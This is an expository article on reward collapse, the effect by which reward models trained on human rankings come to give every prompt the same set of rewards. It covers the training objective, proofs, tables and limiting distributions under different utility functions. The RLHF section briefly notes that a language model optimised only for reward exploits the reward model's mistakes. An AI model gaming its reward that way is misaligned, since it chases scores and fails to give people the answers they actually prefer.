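# Reward collapse: why reward models trained on rankings can give every prompt the same rewards, and prompt-dependent utility functions as a remedy

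## How does a reward model learn from rankings?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to track how much people would like that response. Developers of large language models use these rewards to train their models towards answers that people prefer. They usually train the reward model on rankings, in which a person orders several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Reward collapse occurs when, late in this training, the rewards for every prompt converge to the same set of values. If each prompt has eight responses, for example, the best response gets the same reward whatever the prompt, and so does the response at each lower rank. Song, Cai and colleagues described the effect in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023), traced it to the objective that reward models are trained to maximise,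 and proposed an objective that differs by type of prompt.

They posted the paper in May 2023 and presented it that year at an International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) workshop on preference-based learning, with *A Prompt-Aware Approach to Preference Rankings* added to the title. A revised version followed in October 2025.

### From rankings to a trained language model

Reward models are one part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a widely copied account from OpenAI, describes how RLHF was used to turn GPT-3, which merely continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by hired workers ("labelers"), then took three more steps.

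First, the fine-tuned model produced four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a labeler ranked each set. The whole project employed about 40 labelers.

Next they trained the reward model. They took a fine-tuned language model with 6 billion parameters and removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word. They then used the rankings to train the network to output a single number instead.

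In the last step, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because a model trained only to maximize the reward ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. No person judges the answers during this step, so every adjustment depends on the reward model's scores and how far apart they are.

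People are asked to rank responses because judging is easier than writing. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it. Labelers could instead score each response, say from 1 to 5, but scores need a common scale. One labeler may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same labeler may be stricter on some days than on others. The order of responses to one prompt can stay the same despite these differences, since a strict labeler and a lenient one can still agree on which response is best. They do not always agree, however. The labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another in about 73% of cases.

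A ranking shows which responses are better, but not by how much. The second response may be nearly as good as the first or far worse without changing the ranking. Some data-collection interfaces do record the strength of a preference. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such judgments to a preferred and a rejected response before training, which discards the recorded strength.

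### The training objective

A ranking lists n responses to a prompt x from best to worst as y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, and the network gives them rewards r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The ranking implies that y₁ beats each of the n − 1 responses below it, y₂ beats each of the n − 2 below it, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 ordered pairs. Four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank whole lists because this produced comparisons faster than showing two responses at a time.

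Every pair has a reward gap, the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. The gap is positive when the network orders the pair as the labeler did and negative when it does not. Training applies an increasing function U, the utility function, to each gap and adds up the results:

Training a reward model on a ranking of n responses maximizes the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs with i < j, where U is the utility function and r₁, …, rₙ are the rewards for the responses, ordered from best to worst.

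The full objective adds these sums over all prompts in the dataset, and training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the total. The labeler's ranking determines only which reward is subtracted from which in each pair. The prompt affects the objective only through the rewards the network computes, because U is the same function for every prompt, whether it asks for a poem or the answer to an arithmetic question.

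The usual choice of U is the log-sigmoid utility,

U(z) = log(1/(1 + exp(−cz))),

where c is a positive scale. With c = 1 this is the function that Ouyang and colleagues used. (They wrote it as a loss to minimise, with a minus sign in front, and divided by the number of pairs.) It comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers one response to another with probability

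sigmoid(reward gap) = 1/(1 + exp(−gap)).

Under this assumption, the gap is the logarithm of the odds. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-rewarded response wins about 73% of comparisons, with a gap of 2 about 88%, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. The log-sigmoid utility of a gap is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the labeler's choice. Summing over pairs gives a log-likelihood, so maximising the objective finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable.

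The scale c sets how much the log odds of a preference change with each unit of difference in reward. It matters when rewards have a limited range. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, two rewards can differ by at most 1, so with c = 1 the model can't assign any preference a probability above about 73%. With c = 4, the maximum is about 98%.

The statistical interpretation is less exact than it appears, for two reasons. First, the likelihood treats the pairs as separate comparisons, but pairs from a single ranking are not independent. If y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃, then y₁ must also beat y₃. The second reason matters more for reward collapse. When many people judge the same two responses, the size of the gap in the Bradley–Terry model reflects the share who prefer each one. If 73 out of 100 prefer the first, the best-fitting gap is about 1; if 95 do, it is about 3. With one ranking per prompt,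 each pair has only one outcome, and a larger gap always makes that outcome more probable. Without bounds on the rewards, the fit would keep improving as the gaps grew, which is why the analysis of reward collapse confines rewards to the range from 0 to 1. Within that range, something other than the ranking must determine the sizes of the gaps, because a single ranking contains no information about how strongly anyone preferred one response to another.

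Two properties of the objective are needed later. The first concerns shifts. Add the same constant a to all the rewards of one prompt, and every gap stays as it was:

(rᵢ + a) − (rⱼ + a) = rᵢ − rⱼ.

Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change the objective, and the constant may differ from prompt to prompt. If we raised the reward of every short story by 5 and left the rewards of factual answers alone, the reward model would fit its training data exactly as well as before. The objective therefore gives no basis for comparing the reward of a story with the reward of a factual answer. Only gaps between the rewards of responses to the same prompt have meaning. Ouyang and colleagues noted this and shifted their rewards so that the labelers' own example answers averaged zero. A shift also leaves the goal of the reinforcement-learning step unchanged, since it raises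 the reward of every possible answer to a prompt by the same amount. Doubling all the rewards, however, doubles the gaps, which changes both the objective and the later training of the language model.

The other property is concavity. A function is concave if its graph never bends upwards, so each further unit of input adds no more than the one before. The log-sigmoid utility is strictly concave. With c = 1, widening a gap from 0 to 1 raises the utility by 0.38, from 1 to 2 by 0.19, and from 2 to 3 by only 0.08. Training therefore raises the utility more by widening a narrow gap than by widening an already wide one by the same amount.

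### Open-ended and closed-ended prompts

Using the same U for every prompt matters only if prompts differ enough. Song and colleagues give "Write a short story about your best friend" as an example of an open-ended prompt. It has many acceptable answers of varying quality, so a good reward model should spread their rewards over a continuous range. Their example of a closed-ended prompt is "What is the capital city of New Zealand", where answers are right or wrong and rewards should be either high or low.

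Suppose a labeler ranks eight responses to the question about New Zealand, of which three name Wellington and five name Auckland or Sydney. Because all eight must be put in order, the labeler might place a full sentence above a bare "Wellington" and a hesitant "Auckland, I think" above a confident "Sydney". Training breaks this ranking into 28 ordered pairs, as it would a ranking of eight stories about a best friend. The third response about New Zealand is much better than the fourth, and the first is barely better than the second, while the stories may get worse by even steps. The pairs don't capture this difference because they record only which response ranked higher, not how much better it was.

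In practice, both kinds of prompt appear in the same dataset. In the InstructGPT reward-model data, about 57% of prompts were open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering.

For part of training, the network could plausibly recover the difference by itself, since its input includes the text of the prompt and of each response. All prompts share the same weights, so what the network learns from one ranking affects the rewards it gives for other prompts, and responses with similar wording tend to get similar rewards. Two nearly identical sentences about Wellington would then get similar rewards even though the labeler ranked one above the other. The theory of reward collapse concerns a later stage, the interpolating regime, in which a network large enough to fit every training example has nearly maximised the training objective. Such a network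 can set the rewards for each prompt almost independently of the others, so the objective overrides the effect of similar wording. Song and colleagues prove that the rewards then depend only on the number of responses and on U.

### Other effects with similar names

Song and colleagues write in their abstract that reward collapse occurs in the "terminal phase of training", a phrase from *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). Papyan and colleagues studied networks that sort images into classes, and used the phrase for the stage when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. Across three network designs and seven datasets, they observed "neural collapse", in which the network's internal representations of all the images in a class shrank towards a single point, and the points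 for the different classes moved to equal distances from one another. Reward collapse is similar in that very long training produces the same simple pattern whatever the data. But neural collapse went along with better performance on new images, whereas Song and colleagues regard reward collapse as a defect.

Reward collapse occurs in the reward model, before a language model is trained against it. Several other terms describe problems in the language model, and so concern the last step of RLHF. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), which shares an author with the reward-collapse work, uses "preference collapse" for cases where a language model almost entirely ignores the preferences of a minority. It shows that this can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, because the penalty for drifting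 from the starting model passes on that model's biases. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses "distribution collapse" for the loss of fluency and variety in a language model's text when training only maximises reward. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) attributes the repetitive output of some Llama-2 models to "mode collapse".

The phrase "reward collapse" has a second meaning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* for a reinforcement-learning run that breaks down. They trained a small model to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning, and found that a length penalty on wrong answers eventually ruined the model. In one run, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 66.2% while the average output shrank from about 5,550 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,450. The rewards came from a formula for correctness, length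 and format, not from human rankings.

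## Why does fitting the rankings exactly give every prompt the same rewards?

The training objective is a sum with one term per prompt. For a prompt with n ranked responses the term is

S(r₁, …, rₙ) = the sum of U(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all pairs with i < j,

where rᵢ is the reward of the response ranked i-th. The prompt itself does not appear in S. Given the same n rewards in the same order, S has the same value for a request for a short story as for a question about the capital of New Zealand.

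Let M be the largest value that S can take when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. With |D| prompts in the dataset, the objective can't exceed |D| × M, and it reaches that total only if every prompt's term equals M. This may be impossible in a small network, because the prompts share the same weights and a change that raises S for one prompt may lower it for another. A network flexible enough to set each prompt's rewards independently can maximise every term at once. Maximising the objective then means finding, for each prompt, the n rewards between 0 and 1 that make S as large as possible. This problem is the same for every prompt, so if it has only one solution, every prompt gets the same n rewards.

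Such a network still distinguishes good responses from bad ones, since it has to give the highest reward to the response the labeler ranked first. Only the list of n reward values is the same for every prompt.

### The rewards that maximise S

The form of the solution follows from U being increasing and strictly concave, as the log-sigmoid utility is. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proves the four facts below, each of which has a short argument.

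The rewards that maximise S never contradict the ranking, though they can tie. If a response had a lower reward than the one ranked just below it, swapping the two rewards would increase S. The gap between them would turn from negative to positive, which raises U. Any other response ranks either above both or below both, so its gaps with the two would trade places and their total utility would stay the same. With eight responses and the log-sigmoid utility at c = 4, the best two responses tie with a reward of 1. Lowering the second response's reward would create a gap with the first but narrow its gaps with the six responses below it, which would reduce S overall.

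The top reward is 1 and the bottom reward is 0. The best response is preferred in every pair it belongs to, so raising its reward r₁ widens n − 1 gaps and narrows none. The maximum therefore has r₁ at its upper limit and, by the same reasoning, rₙ at its lower limit.

Only one list of rewards maximizes S. Suppose two different lists both did. In the list halfway between them, each gap is the average of the two corresponding gaps. Because U is strictly concave, the utility of an average gap is higher than the average of the two utilities whenever the gaps differ. At least one pair of gaps must differ, since two lists with identical gaps could differ only by a constant shift, and both lists start at 1. The halfway list would then give S a value above its maximum, which is impossible.

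This result requires U to be strictly concave. With the linear utility U(z) = z and three responses, S equals 2r₁ − 2r₃. The middle reward, r₂, cancels out, so it could differ between prompts.

The solution is symmetric, meaning the i-th reward from the top equals 1 minus the i-th reward from the bottom. Replacing each rᵢ with 1 − rₙ₊₁₋ᵢ turns the list upside down. The new list has the same gaps, attached to different pairs, so S is unchanged. Since only one list maximises S, the new and old lists must be the same.

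These facts fully determine the rewards for rankings of two or three responses. Two responses get 1 and 0. Three responses get 1, 0.5 and 0 under any increasing and strictly concave U, because symmetry makes the middle reward equal to 1 minus itself. The middle response therefore gets 0.5 whether it is almost as good as the best or almost as bad as the worst.

### Four responses with the log-sigmoid utility

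With four responses the choice of U begins to matter. By the facts above, the rewards must be 1, 1 − a, a and 0 for some a between 0 and 0.5. Of the six gaps, two equal a (first to second, third to fourth), two equal 1 − a (first to third, second to fourth), one equals 1 − 2a (second to third) and one equals 1 (first to fourth). Hence

S(a) = 2U(a) + 2U(1 − a) + U(1 − 2a) + U(1).

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by 2 gives

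U′(a) = U′(1 − a) + U′(1 − 2a).

The left side is the benefit of widening the two outer gaps a little, and the right side is the cost of narrowing the other gaps that depend on a. For the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4,

U′(z) = 4/(1 + exp(4z)).

At a = 0.25 the left side is 1.08 and the right side is 0.67, so a larger a would increase S. At a = 0.35 the left side is 0.79 and the right side is 1.20, so a is too large. Both sides equal about 0.92 when a is about 0.303, so the four rewards are about 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0.

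Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rewards imply that 77% of people would prefer the best response to the second, 83% the second to the third, and 98% the best to the worst. These percentages are the same for every prompt in the dataset. No one measured them; they follow from U, the number of responses and the limits on the rewards.

Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would suit four answers about New Zealand's capital, two right and two wrong, but they give S a value of −1.46, against −0.85 for the shared rewards. They make the observed comparisons only about 54% as probable as the shared rewards do. The loss comes almost entirely from the two pairs with no gap, right against right and wrong against wrong. The labeler had to rank one answer in each pair above the other, and a reward model that scores them equally gives that order a probability of only one half. Even rewards of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0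 leave S 0.29 below its maximum. Continued training moves a flexible network away from all such rewards and towards 0.70 and 0.30 for the middle two answers.

### When the fit is close but not exact

Training stops short of the maximum, so an argument about the exact maximum doesn't show how close a network must get before its rewards look alike across prompts. The October 2025 revision of *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* answers this with a theorem. It requires U to be strongly concave, which means that the graph of U bends downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Formally, for some positive number μ, the second derivative of U is at most −μ for all gaps between −1 and 1.

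Write m₁, …, mₙ for the shared rewards that maximise S. The theorem then runs as follows.

If every prompt has n responses, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the objective is within μnε²/2 of its maximum |D| × M, then for each prompt there is a constant t such that every reward rᵢ is within ε of mᵢ + t.

The constant t may vary from prompt to prompt. It appears because S depends only on the gaps between rewards, so S alone doesn't limit how far all n rewards can shift together.

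The proof measures how quickly S falls as the rewards move away from the shared ones. Let dᵢ = rᵢ − mᵢ be the deviation of the i-th reward, and let t be the average of the n deviations. Move in a straight line from the shared rewards to the actual ones. The gap between responses i and j changes steadily along the way, by dᵢ − dⱼ in total, so its utility has a second derivative of at most −μ(dᵢ − dⱼ)². Adding over all pairs uses an identity from elementary algebra:

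the sum of (dᵢ − dⱼ)² over all pairs = n × the sum of (dᵢ − t)² over all responses.

S therefore curves downwards along the line by at least μn times the sum of (dᵢ − t)². It can't be rising at the start of the line either, since the line starts at the maximum. Together these give

M − S(r₁, …, rₙ) ≥ (μn/2) × the sum of (dᵢ − t)².

The left side is the prompt's shortfall. No prompt has a negative shortfall, so no prompt's shortfall can exceed the dataset's total. If the total is at most μnε²/2, then for every prompt the sum of (dᵢ − t)² is at most ε², and each dᵢ is within ε of t.

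The limits on the rewards also bound the shift t. The shared top reward is 1, and no actual reward can exceed 1, so d₁ is zero or negative. Since t is within ε of d₁, t is at most ε. Similarly, dₙ is zero or positive, so t is at least −ε. Each reward therefore lies within 2ε of its shared value, without any shift.

This result is rigorous, but its condition is extremely hard to meet. For the log-sigmoid utility with c = 4, μ is about 0.28. With eight responses per prompt and ε = 0.1, the objective for the whole dataset can fall short of its maximum by only μnε²/2, or about 0.011. The maximum M for one such prompt is about −5.75. For 33,000 prompts, the number in the InstructGPT reward-model data, the maximum would be about −190,000, and the objective would have to come within one part in 17 million of it.

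A single prompt can break the condition. Suppose the network fits every other prompt perfectly but gives the eight answers about New Zealand sensible rewards, 1 for the three that name Wellington and 0 for the five that don't. That prompt alone falls short by about 3.5, more than 300 times the permitted total. The theorem then doesn't apply to any prompt, even though all the others have collapsed.

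A weaker but more useful statement follows from the same inequality by averaging it over prompts. If the mean shortfall per prompt is δ, then

the mean over prompts of the sum of (dᵢ − t)² ≤ 2δ/(nμ).

In the example, a mean shortfall of up to 0.011 per prompt is enough to keep this mean squared deviation within 0.01, whereas the theorem allowed a total shortfall of only 0.011 for the entire dataset. The deviation is summed over all eight responses, so dividing by eight gives the mean squared deviation per reward. A mean shortfall of up to 0.09, or about 1.6% of the size of M, keeps the typical (root-mean-square) deviation per reward within about 0.1. However, this bound applies only to the average over prompts. With a mean shortfall of 0.09, about one prompt in 40 could have the sensible New Zealand rewards while all the rest collapsed exactly.

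Both bounds are also conservative, because μ is U's smallest curvature in the range. The log-sigmoid utility curves least at gaps of 1 and −1, and with c = 4, its curvature at a gap of zero is about 14 times as large. A network's rewards may therefore be close to the shared ones even when its objective is further from the maximum than either bound allows. Raising the scale c from 4 to 10 lowers μ to about 0.0045 and reduces the total shortfall that the theorem permits from 0.011 to about 0.0002.

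### Can a network fit every ranking?

The argument assumes that the network can give any reward to any response. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* gives a sufficient condition for a simple model to do this. The model describes each prompt and response by d fixed numbers, called features, and passes a weighted sum of them through a sigmoid, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The condition is that d is at least |D| × n, the number of responses in the whole dataset. Each desired reward gives one linear equation for the d weights. If there are at least as many weights as equations, and no response's features are a combination of the other responses' features, the equations have a solution for any desired rewards. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so this model can get arbitrarily close to the maximum but cannot reach it.

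Few reward models would meet this condition through their final layer alone. A dataset of 33,000 prompts with eight responses each contains 264,000 responses, while the final layer of a language model usually has only thousands of features. But training also adjusts the other layers, and the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Much smaller networks can, in principle, fit the rankings exactly. In *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved that a transformer, the type of network that nearly all large language models use, can store a label for each of N input texts with a number of parameters that grows roughly in proportion to √N. The labels must come from a finite set. A fully collapsed reward model meets this condition because it needs only n different values, one for each rank. For 264,000 texts, √N is about 500. The result omits constant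 and logarithmic factors, but the InstructGPT reward model had 6 billion parameters, which leaves ample room for them.

The proof assumes that the vectors representing different words are not too close together, and it shows only that suitable weights exist. Kajitsuka and Sato construct a network 14 units wide and very deep, unlike any reward model in use, and ordinary training might never reach comparable weights. Size is thus unlikely to prevent a modern reward model from collapsing, but whether training brings it near enough to the maximum has to be tested by experiment.

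### The assumptions

The collapse argument depends on these conditions:

- Rewards lie in a fixed range, since otherwise wider gaps would always improve the fit. The range need not run from 0 to 1. Rewards between 0 and 4 with c = 1 pose the same problem as rewards between 0 and 1 with c = 4, apart from the units.
- All prompts have the same utility function. Other choices of U produce other shared rewards, but the rewards are still shared.
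- Each prompt has one ranking, free of contradictions, and training uses every pair in it. If two labelers ranked the same responses differently, S would contain some pairs in both directions, and the best rewards would depend on where the labelers disagreed.
- Every prompt has the same number of responses. Otherwise prompts share rewards only with prompts whose rankings are equally long: three responses get 1, 0.5 and 0, while four get 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Dividing each prompt's term by its number of pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, changes how much the prompt counts in the total but not which rewards maximise its term.
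- The network fits the rankings almost perfectly. It must be flexible enough, training must continue long enough, and no ranking may contain the same response twice, since a network necessarily gives identical texts identical rewards.

Rewards can depend on rank even when a network memorises no individual rankings. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse such a case. Suppose a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a judge who makes no mistakes picks the best. Training then pairs this winner with a separate response drawn at random from the same language model. The random response is sometimes better than the winner, so the dataset contains contradictory pairs and the best-fitting gaps are finite. Pukdee and colleagues derive the rewards that an unlimited amount of such data would produce. Let p be the probability that the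 language model writes a particular response, and F the probability that it writes something no better than that response, including the response itself. The reward is

log((Fᴺ − (F − p)ᴺ)/p) + a constant for the prompt.

This formula does not depend on how strong the judge's preferences are. Any particular story is very improbable, so its reward is close to (N − 1) × log F plus a constant. With N = 4, a story of median quality scores about 2.1 below the best, whether the language model's stories vary enormously in quality or are all nearly equally good.

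The reward gaps can differ between factual questions, because a single answer can have a high probability. If the language model answers "Wellington" half the time and "Auckland" otherwise, the gap between their rewards is about 2.7. If it answers "Wellington" nine times in ten, the gap grows to about 7.0. The gap changes with how often the language model gives each answer, even though "Wellington" is equally correct in both cases.

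## What do the shared rewards look like under different utility functions?

When a network fits every ranking, a prompt's rewards depend only on the number of responses and the utility function U. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* works out these rewards for three families of U:

- Positive powers, U(z) = z^γ with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, for example, the utility is the square root of the gap.
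- Negative powers, U(z) = −z^(−γ) with γ above 0 and at most 1, such as −1/z. The minus sign in front makes the function increase with the gap. (The October 2025 revision drops the minus sign in the exponent where it defines this family, but its theorem includes it.)
- Log-sigmoid utilities with different scales c.

The logarithm, U(z) = log z, connects the two power families. Adding a constant to U or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which rewards are best, so z^γ gives the same rewards as (z^γ − 1)/γ, which approaches log z as γ falls to 0. The negative powers approach log z in the same way. At the other end of the positive powers, γ = 1 gives U(z) = z, a straight line and so not strictly concave.

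The shared rewards depend on how quickly the slope U′(z) falls as the gap z widens, because the slope is the benefit of widening a gap a little further. Under U(z) = z, the slope is 1 at every gap. Under −1/z, it is 1/z², so widening a gap of 0.1 adds about 100 times as much utility as widening a gap of 1 by the same small amount. The log-sigmoid utility with c = 4 has a slope of 2 at a gap of zero and 0.07 at a gap of 1. The best rewards keep neighbouring responses apart if the slope falls steeply, but if it hardly falls, they have narrower gaps between neighbours and a wider separation between the top and bottom halves of the ranking.

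### Two to eight responses

If rankings contain only two or three responses, a developer can't change the fully fitted rewards by switching from one increasing, strictly concave U to another. With three responses, symmetry fixes the middle reward at 0.5 for every such U.

With four responses the rewards are 1, 1 − a, a and 0, and the best a satisfies

U′(a) = U′(1 − a) + U′(1 − 2a).

If the left side is smaller than the right at a = 0, the best a is 0 and the responses tie in pairs. The table gives both sides of the condition at the best a. It also lists the four highest of the eight rewards; by symmetry, the other four are 1 minus these.

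| Utility | U′(a) | U′(1 − a) + U′(1 − 2a) | Four responses | Best four of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| log-sigmoid, c = 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0.76 |
| z^0.8 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1, 0.97, 0.03, 0 | 1, 1.00, 0.99, 0.82 |
| log z | 3.62 | 3.62 | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | 1, 0.94, 0.80, 0.60 |
| log-sigmoid, c = 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 1, 1, 0.80, 0.60 |
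| −1/z | 9.81 | 9.81 | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | 1, 0.88, 0.73, 0.58 |

For log z the condition reduces to 5a² − 5a + 1 = 0, so a is exactly (5 − √5)/10. The other non-zero values of a come from solving the condition numerically.

With eight responses and the log-sigmoid utility at c = 4, the rewards are about 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The second response ties with the first because lowering its reward slightly would add to S at a rate of 2 but subtract from it at a rate of about 2.56. The third response's reward is 0.80 because the two rates are equal there, at about 2.51 each.

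### Charges on a wire

Physicists and mathematicians studied this optimisation problem long before anyone trained a reward model. Suppose n equal electric charges can slide along a straight wire from 0 to 1, and two charges a distance z apart have energy −U(z). Maximising S then minimises the total energy, and U′(z) is the repulsive force between the two charges. The utility U(z) = −1/z gives the ordinary inverse-square force between electric charges.

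Amore and Jacobo (2018) recount in *Thomson problem in one dimension* that J. J. Thomson asked how charges arrange themselves on a sphere as part of a model of the atom. They add that James Clerk Maxwell had considered charges on a straight wire in one of his last papers, and that several later authors rediscovered that problem.

The condition for four responses is that the forces balance on the charge at a. The charge at 0 pushes it inwards with force U′(a), while the charges at 1 − a and 1 push it outwards with forces U′(1 − 2a) and U′(1 − a). A charge comes to rest where the forces on it balance or where they press it against an end of the wire.

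Under U(z) = z, the force is the same at every distance, so only the number of charges on each side matters. A charge with more charges below it than above moves to 1, and half the charges settle at each end. An inverse-square force is far stronger between neighbours than between distant charges, so the charges spread out almost evenly. The log-sigmoid force never exceeds c/2, even when two charges touch, so enough charges further down the wire can hold two or more together at the end, as in the list for eight responses at c = 4.

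### The limit for many responses

As n grows, the shared rewards for each of these utilities settle into a limiting distribution. For the power families the limit is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters. When both equal a, its density at x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(a − 1).

With a below 1 the density is U-shaped, highest near 0 and 1. With a = 1 it is uniform. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* gives these limits:

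- for z^γ, Beta((1 − γ)/2, (1 − γ)/2);
- for log z, Beta(1/2, 1/2);
- for −z^(−γ), Beta((1 + γ)/2, (1 + γ)/2), which is uniform for −1/z.

For U(z) = z, half of the rewards are 0 and half are 1.

Since the variance of Beta(a, a) is 1/(4(2a + 1)), the standard deviation of the rewards is 1/(2√(2 − γ)) for positive powers and 1/(2√(2 + γ)) for negative ones.

| Utility | Limiting distribution | Standard deviation |
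|---|---|---|
| z | half at 0, half at 1 | 0.50 |
| z^0.8 | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| z^0.2 | Beta(0.4, 0.4) | 0.37 |
| log z | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| −z^(−0.5) | Beta(0.75, 0.75) | 0.32 |
| −1/z | uniform | 0.29 |

U(z) = z spreads the rewards as widely as possible, giving them a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for any distribution between 0 and 1. The differences between utility functions are easier to see in the share of rewards near 0 or 1. Under z^0.8, about 81% of the rewards lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, compared with 41% under log z and 20% under −1/z.

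### Proving the limits for positive powers

With many responses, the average utility over all ranked pairs is close to the expected utility of the distance between two independent random draws from the reward distribution. Call the draws X and X′. The limiting distribution should therefore maximise

E U(|X − X′|),

where E stands for the expected value.

*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* proves this for any U that is bounded, increasing and strongly concave. Because all rewards lie between 0 and 1, any sequence of reward distributions has a convergent subsequence. Its limit must have at least as high an expected utility as any other distribution, because n rewards can approximate that other distribution but cannot have a higher expected utility than the optimal n rewards. The limit must also be symmetric, because the shared rewards are symmetric for every n. Strong concavity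 allows only one symmetric maximiser, so every convergent subsequence has the same limit and the whole sequence converges to it.

To find the maximiser, we guess a distribution and test it. The distribution is optimal if the expected utility of the distance from a random draw X to a fixed point c, E U(|X − c|), is the same for every c between 0 and 1. On the wire, this means that an extra charge would have the same energy wherever it was placed. *The microscopic weighting on a metric space* (2026) traces the idea to Alexander and Stolarsky, and cites Björck for the related problem of maximising positive powers of distance.

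The test works because of an inequality. Let X and X′ be draws from one distribution and Y and Y′ draws from another. Then

2 E U(|X − Y|) ≥ E U(|X − X′|) + E U(|Y − Y′|).

The inequality means that draws from two different distributions are on average at least as far apart, measured by U, as draws from the same distribution. Suppose the distribution of X passes the test, with expected utility K to every point. Then E U(|X − Y|) = K, because the expected utility is K whatever value Y takes, and E U(|X − X′|) = K for the same reason. The inequality becomes 2K ≥ K + E U(|Y − Y′|), so the other distribution's expected utility is at most K.

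For U(z) = z, the inequality can be proved by writing the distance between two points as the total length of the positions u between them. The expected distance is then the integral over u of the probability that u separates the points. Let F(u) be the probability that X is at most u, and G(u) the probability that Y is. The probability that u separates X from Y is F(1 − G) + G(1 − F). For X and X′ it is 2F(1 − F), and for Y and Y′ it is 2G(1 − G). Subtracting the right side of the inequality from the left leaves 2(F − G)² at each u, which is never negative. *When Positivity Matters* (2026) uses this representation of distance to prove the result on a line before extending it to higher dimensions.

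For z^γ the difference is again a sum of squares, but the proof uses waves instead of separating positions. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* writes z^γ as a positively weighted sum of the functions 1 − cos(tz) over all frequencies t. At each frequency, the left side minus the right side is proportional to the squared difference between the two distributions' Fourier transforms. The paper adapted this part of its proof from a 2017 answer by Sangchul Lee on Mathematics Stack Exchange.

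The inequality holds for every increasing concave U with a finite value at zero, including the log-sigmoid utilities. Apart from a constant, such a U is a weighted sum of functions that rise linearly up to some gap w and then stay flat. For each of these functions, the difference between the two sides comes from taking the share of each distribution that falls in a window of width w, squaring the difference between the shares, and adding the squares over all positions of the window. Because it is a sum of squares, the total cannot be negative.

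What remains is to check the guesses. With half of the rewards at each end, the expected distance to a point c is

½ × c + ½ × (1 − c) = ½,

whatever c is. This confirms the limit for U(z) = z.

For z^γ the guess is Beta((1 − γ)/2, (1 − γ)/2). Substituting x = sin²θ turns the expected utility to c into a constant times the average, over angles θ between 0 and 90 degrees, of

|(1 − c) tan θ − c/tan θ|^γ.

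The expression between the bars changes with c at any one angle, but the share of angles at which its absolute value exceeds a threshold T is the same for every c. At c = 0 the expression is tan θ, which exceeds T for all angles above arctan T, and the calculation for other values of c gives the same share. The average is therefore also the same for every c, so the Beta distribution passes the test.

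### Older results for negative powers

That convergence theorem requires a bounded utility, so it doesn't cover log z or the negative powers, which fall without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. For these utilities, *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* relies on existing work about points that minimise energy.

For powers between 0 and 1, the constant-energy test still works. Benko, Dragnev and Orive (2019), in *On point-mass Riesz external fields on the real axis*, give the minimum-energy density on an interval from −a to a for charges whose energy is 1/distance^s. It is proportional to

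1/(a² − x²)^((1 − s)/2).

Shifting and rescaling the interval to [0, 1] gives Beta((1 + s)/2, (1 + s)/2), which is the limiting reward distribution for the utility −z^(−γ) when s = γ. The logarithm is treated as the case s = 0.

Both power families follow from one classical result. In *On the solution of a Riesz equilibrium problem and integral identities*, Chafaï, Saff and Womersley (2021) restate a theorem by Marcel Riesz about charges inside a ball in two or more dimensions, and note that George Pólya and Gábor Szegő had already treated one, two and three dimensions. In one dimension the ball is an interval, and Riesz's formula becomes the density above. Values of s between −1 and 0 give the limits for the positive powers.

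Physicists likewise treat the two families as one system, called the Riesz gas. *Pair correlation function of the one-dimensional Riesz gas* (2022) notes that when hard walls confine a Riesz gas with s between −1 and 1, its density rises without limit towards the walls. The density of the shared rewards rises in the same way near 0 and 1.

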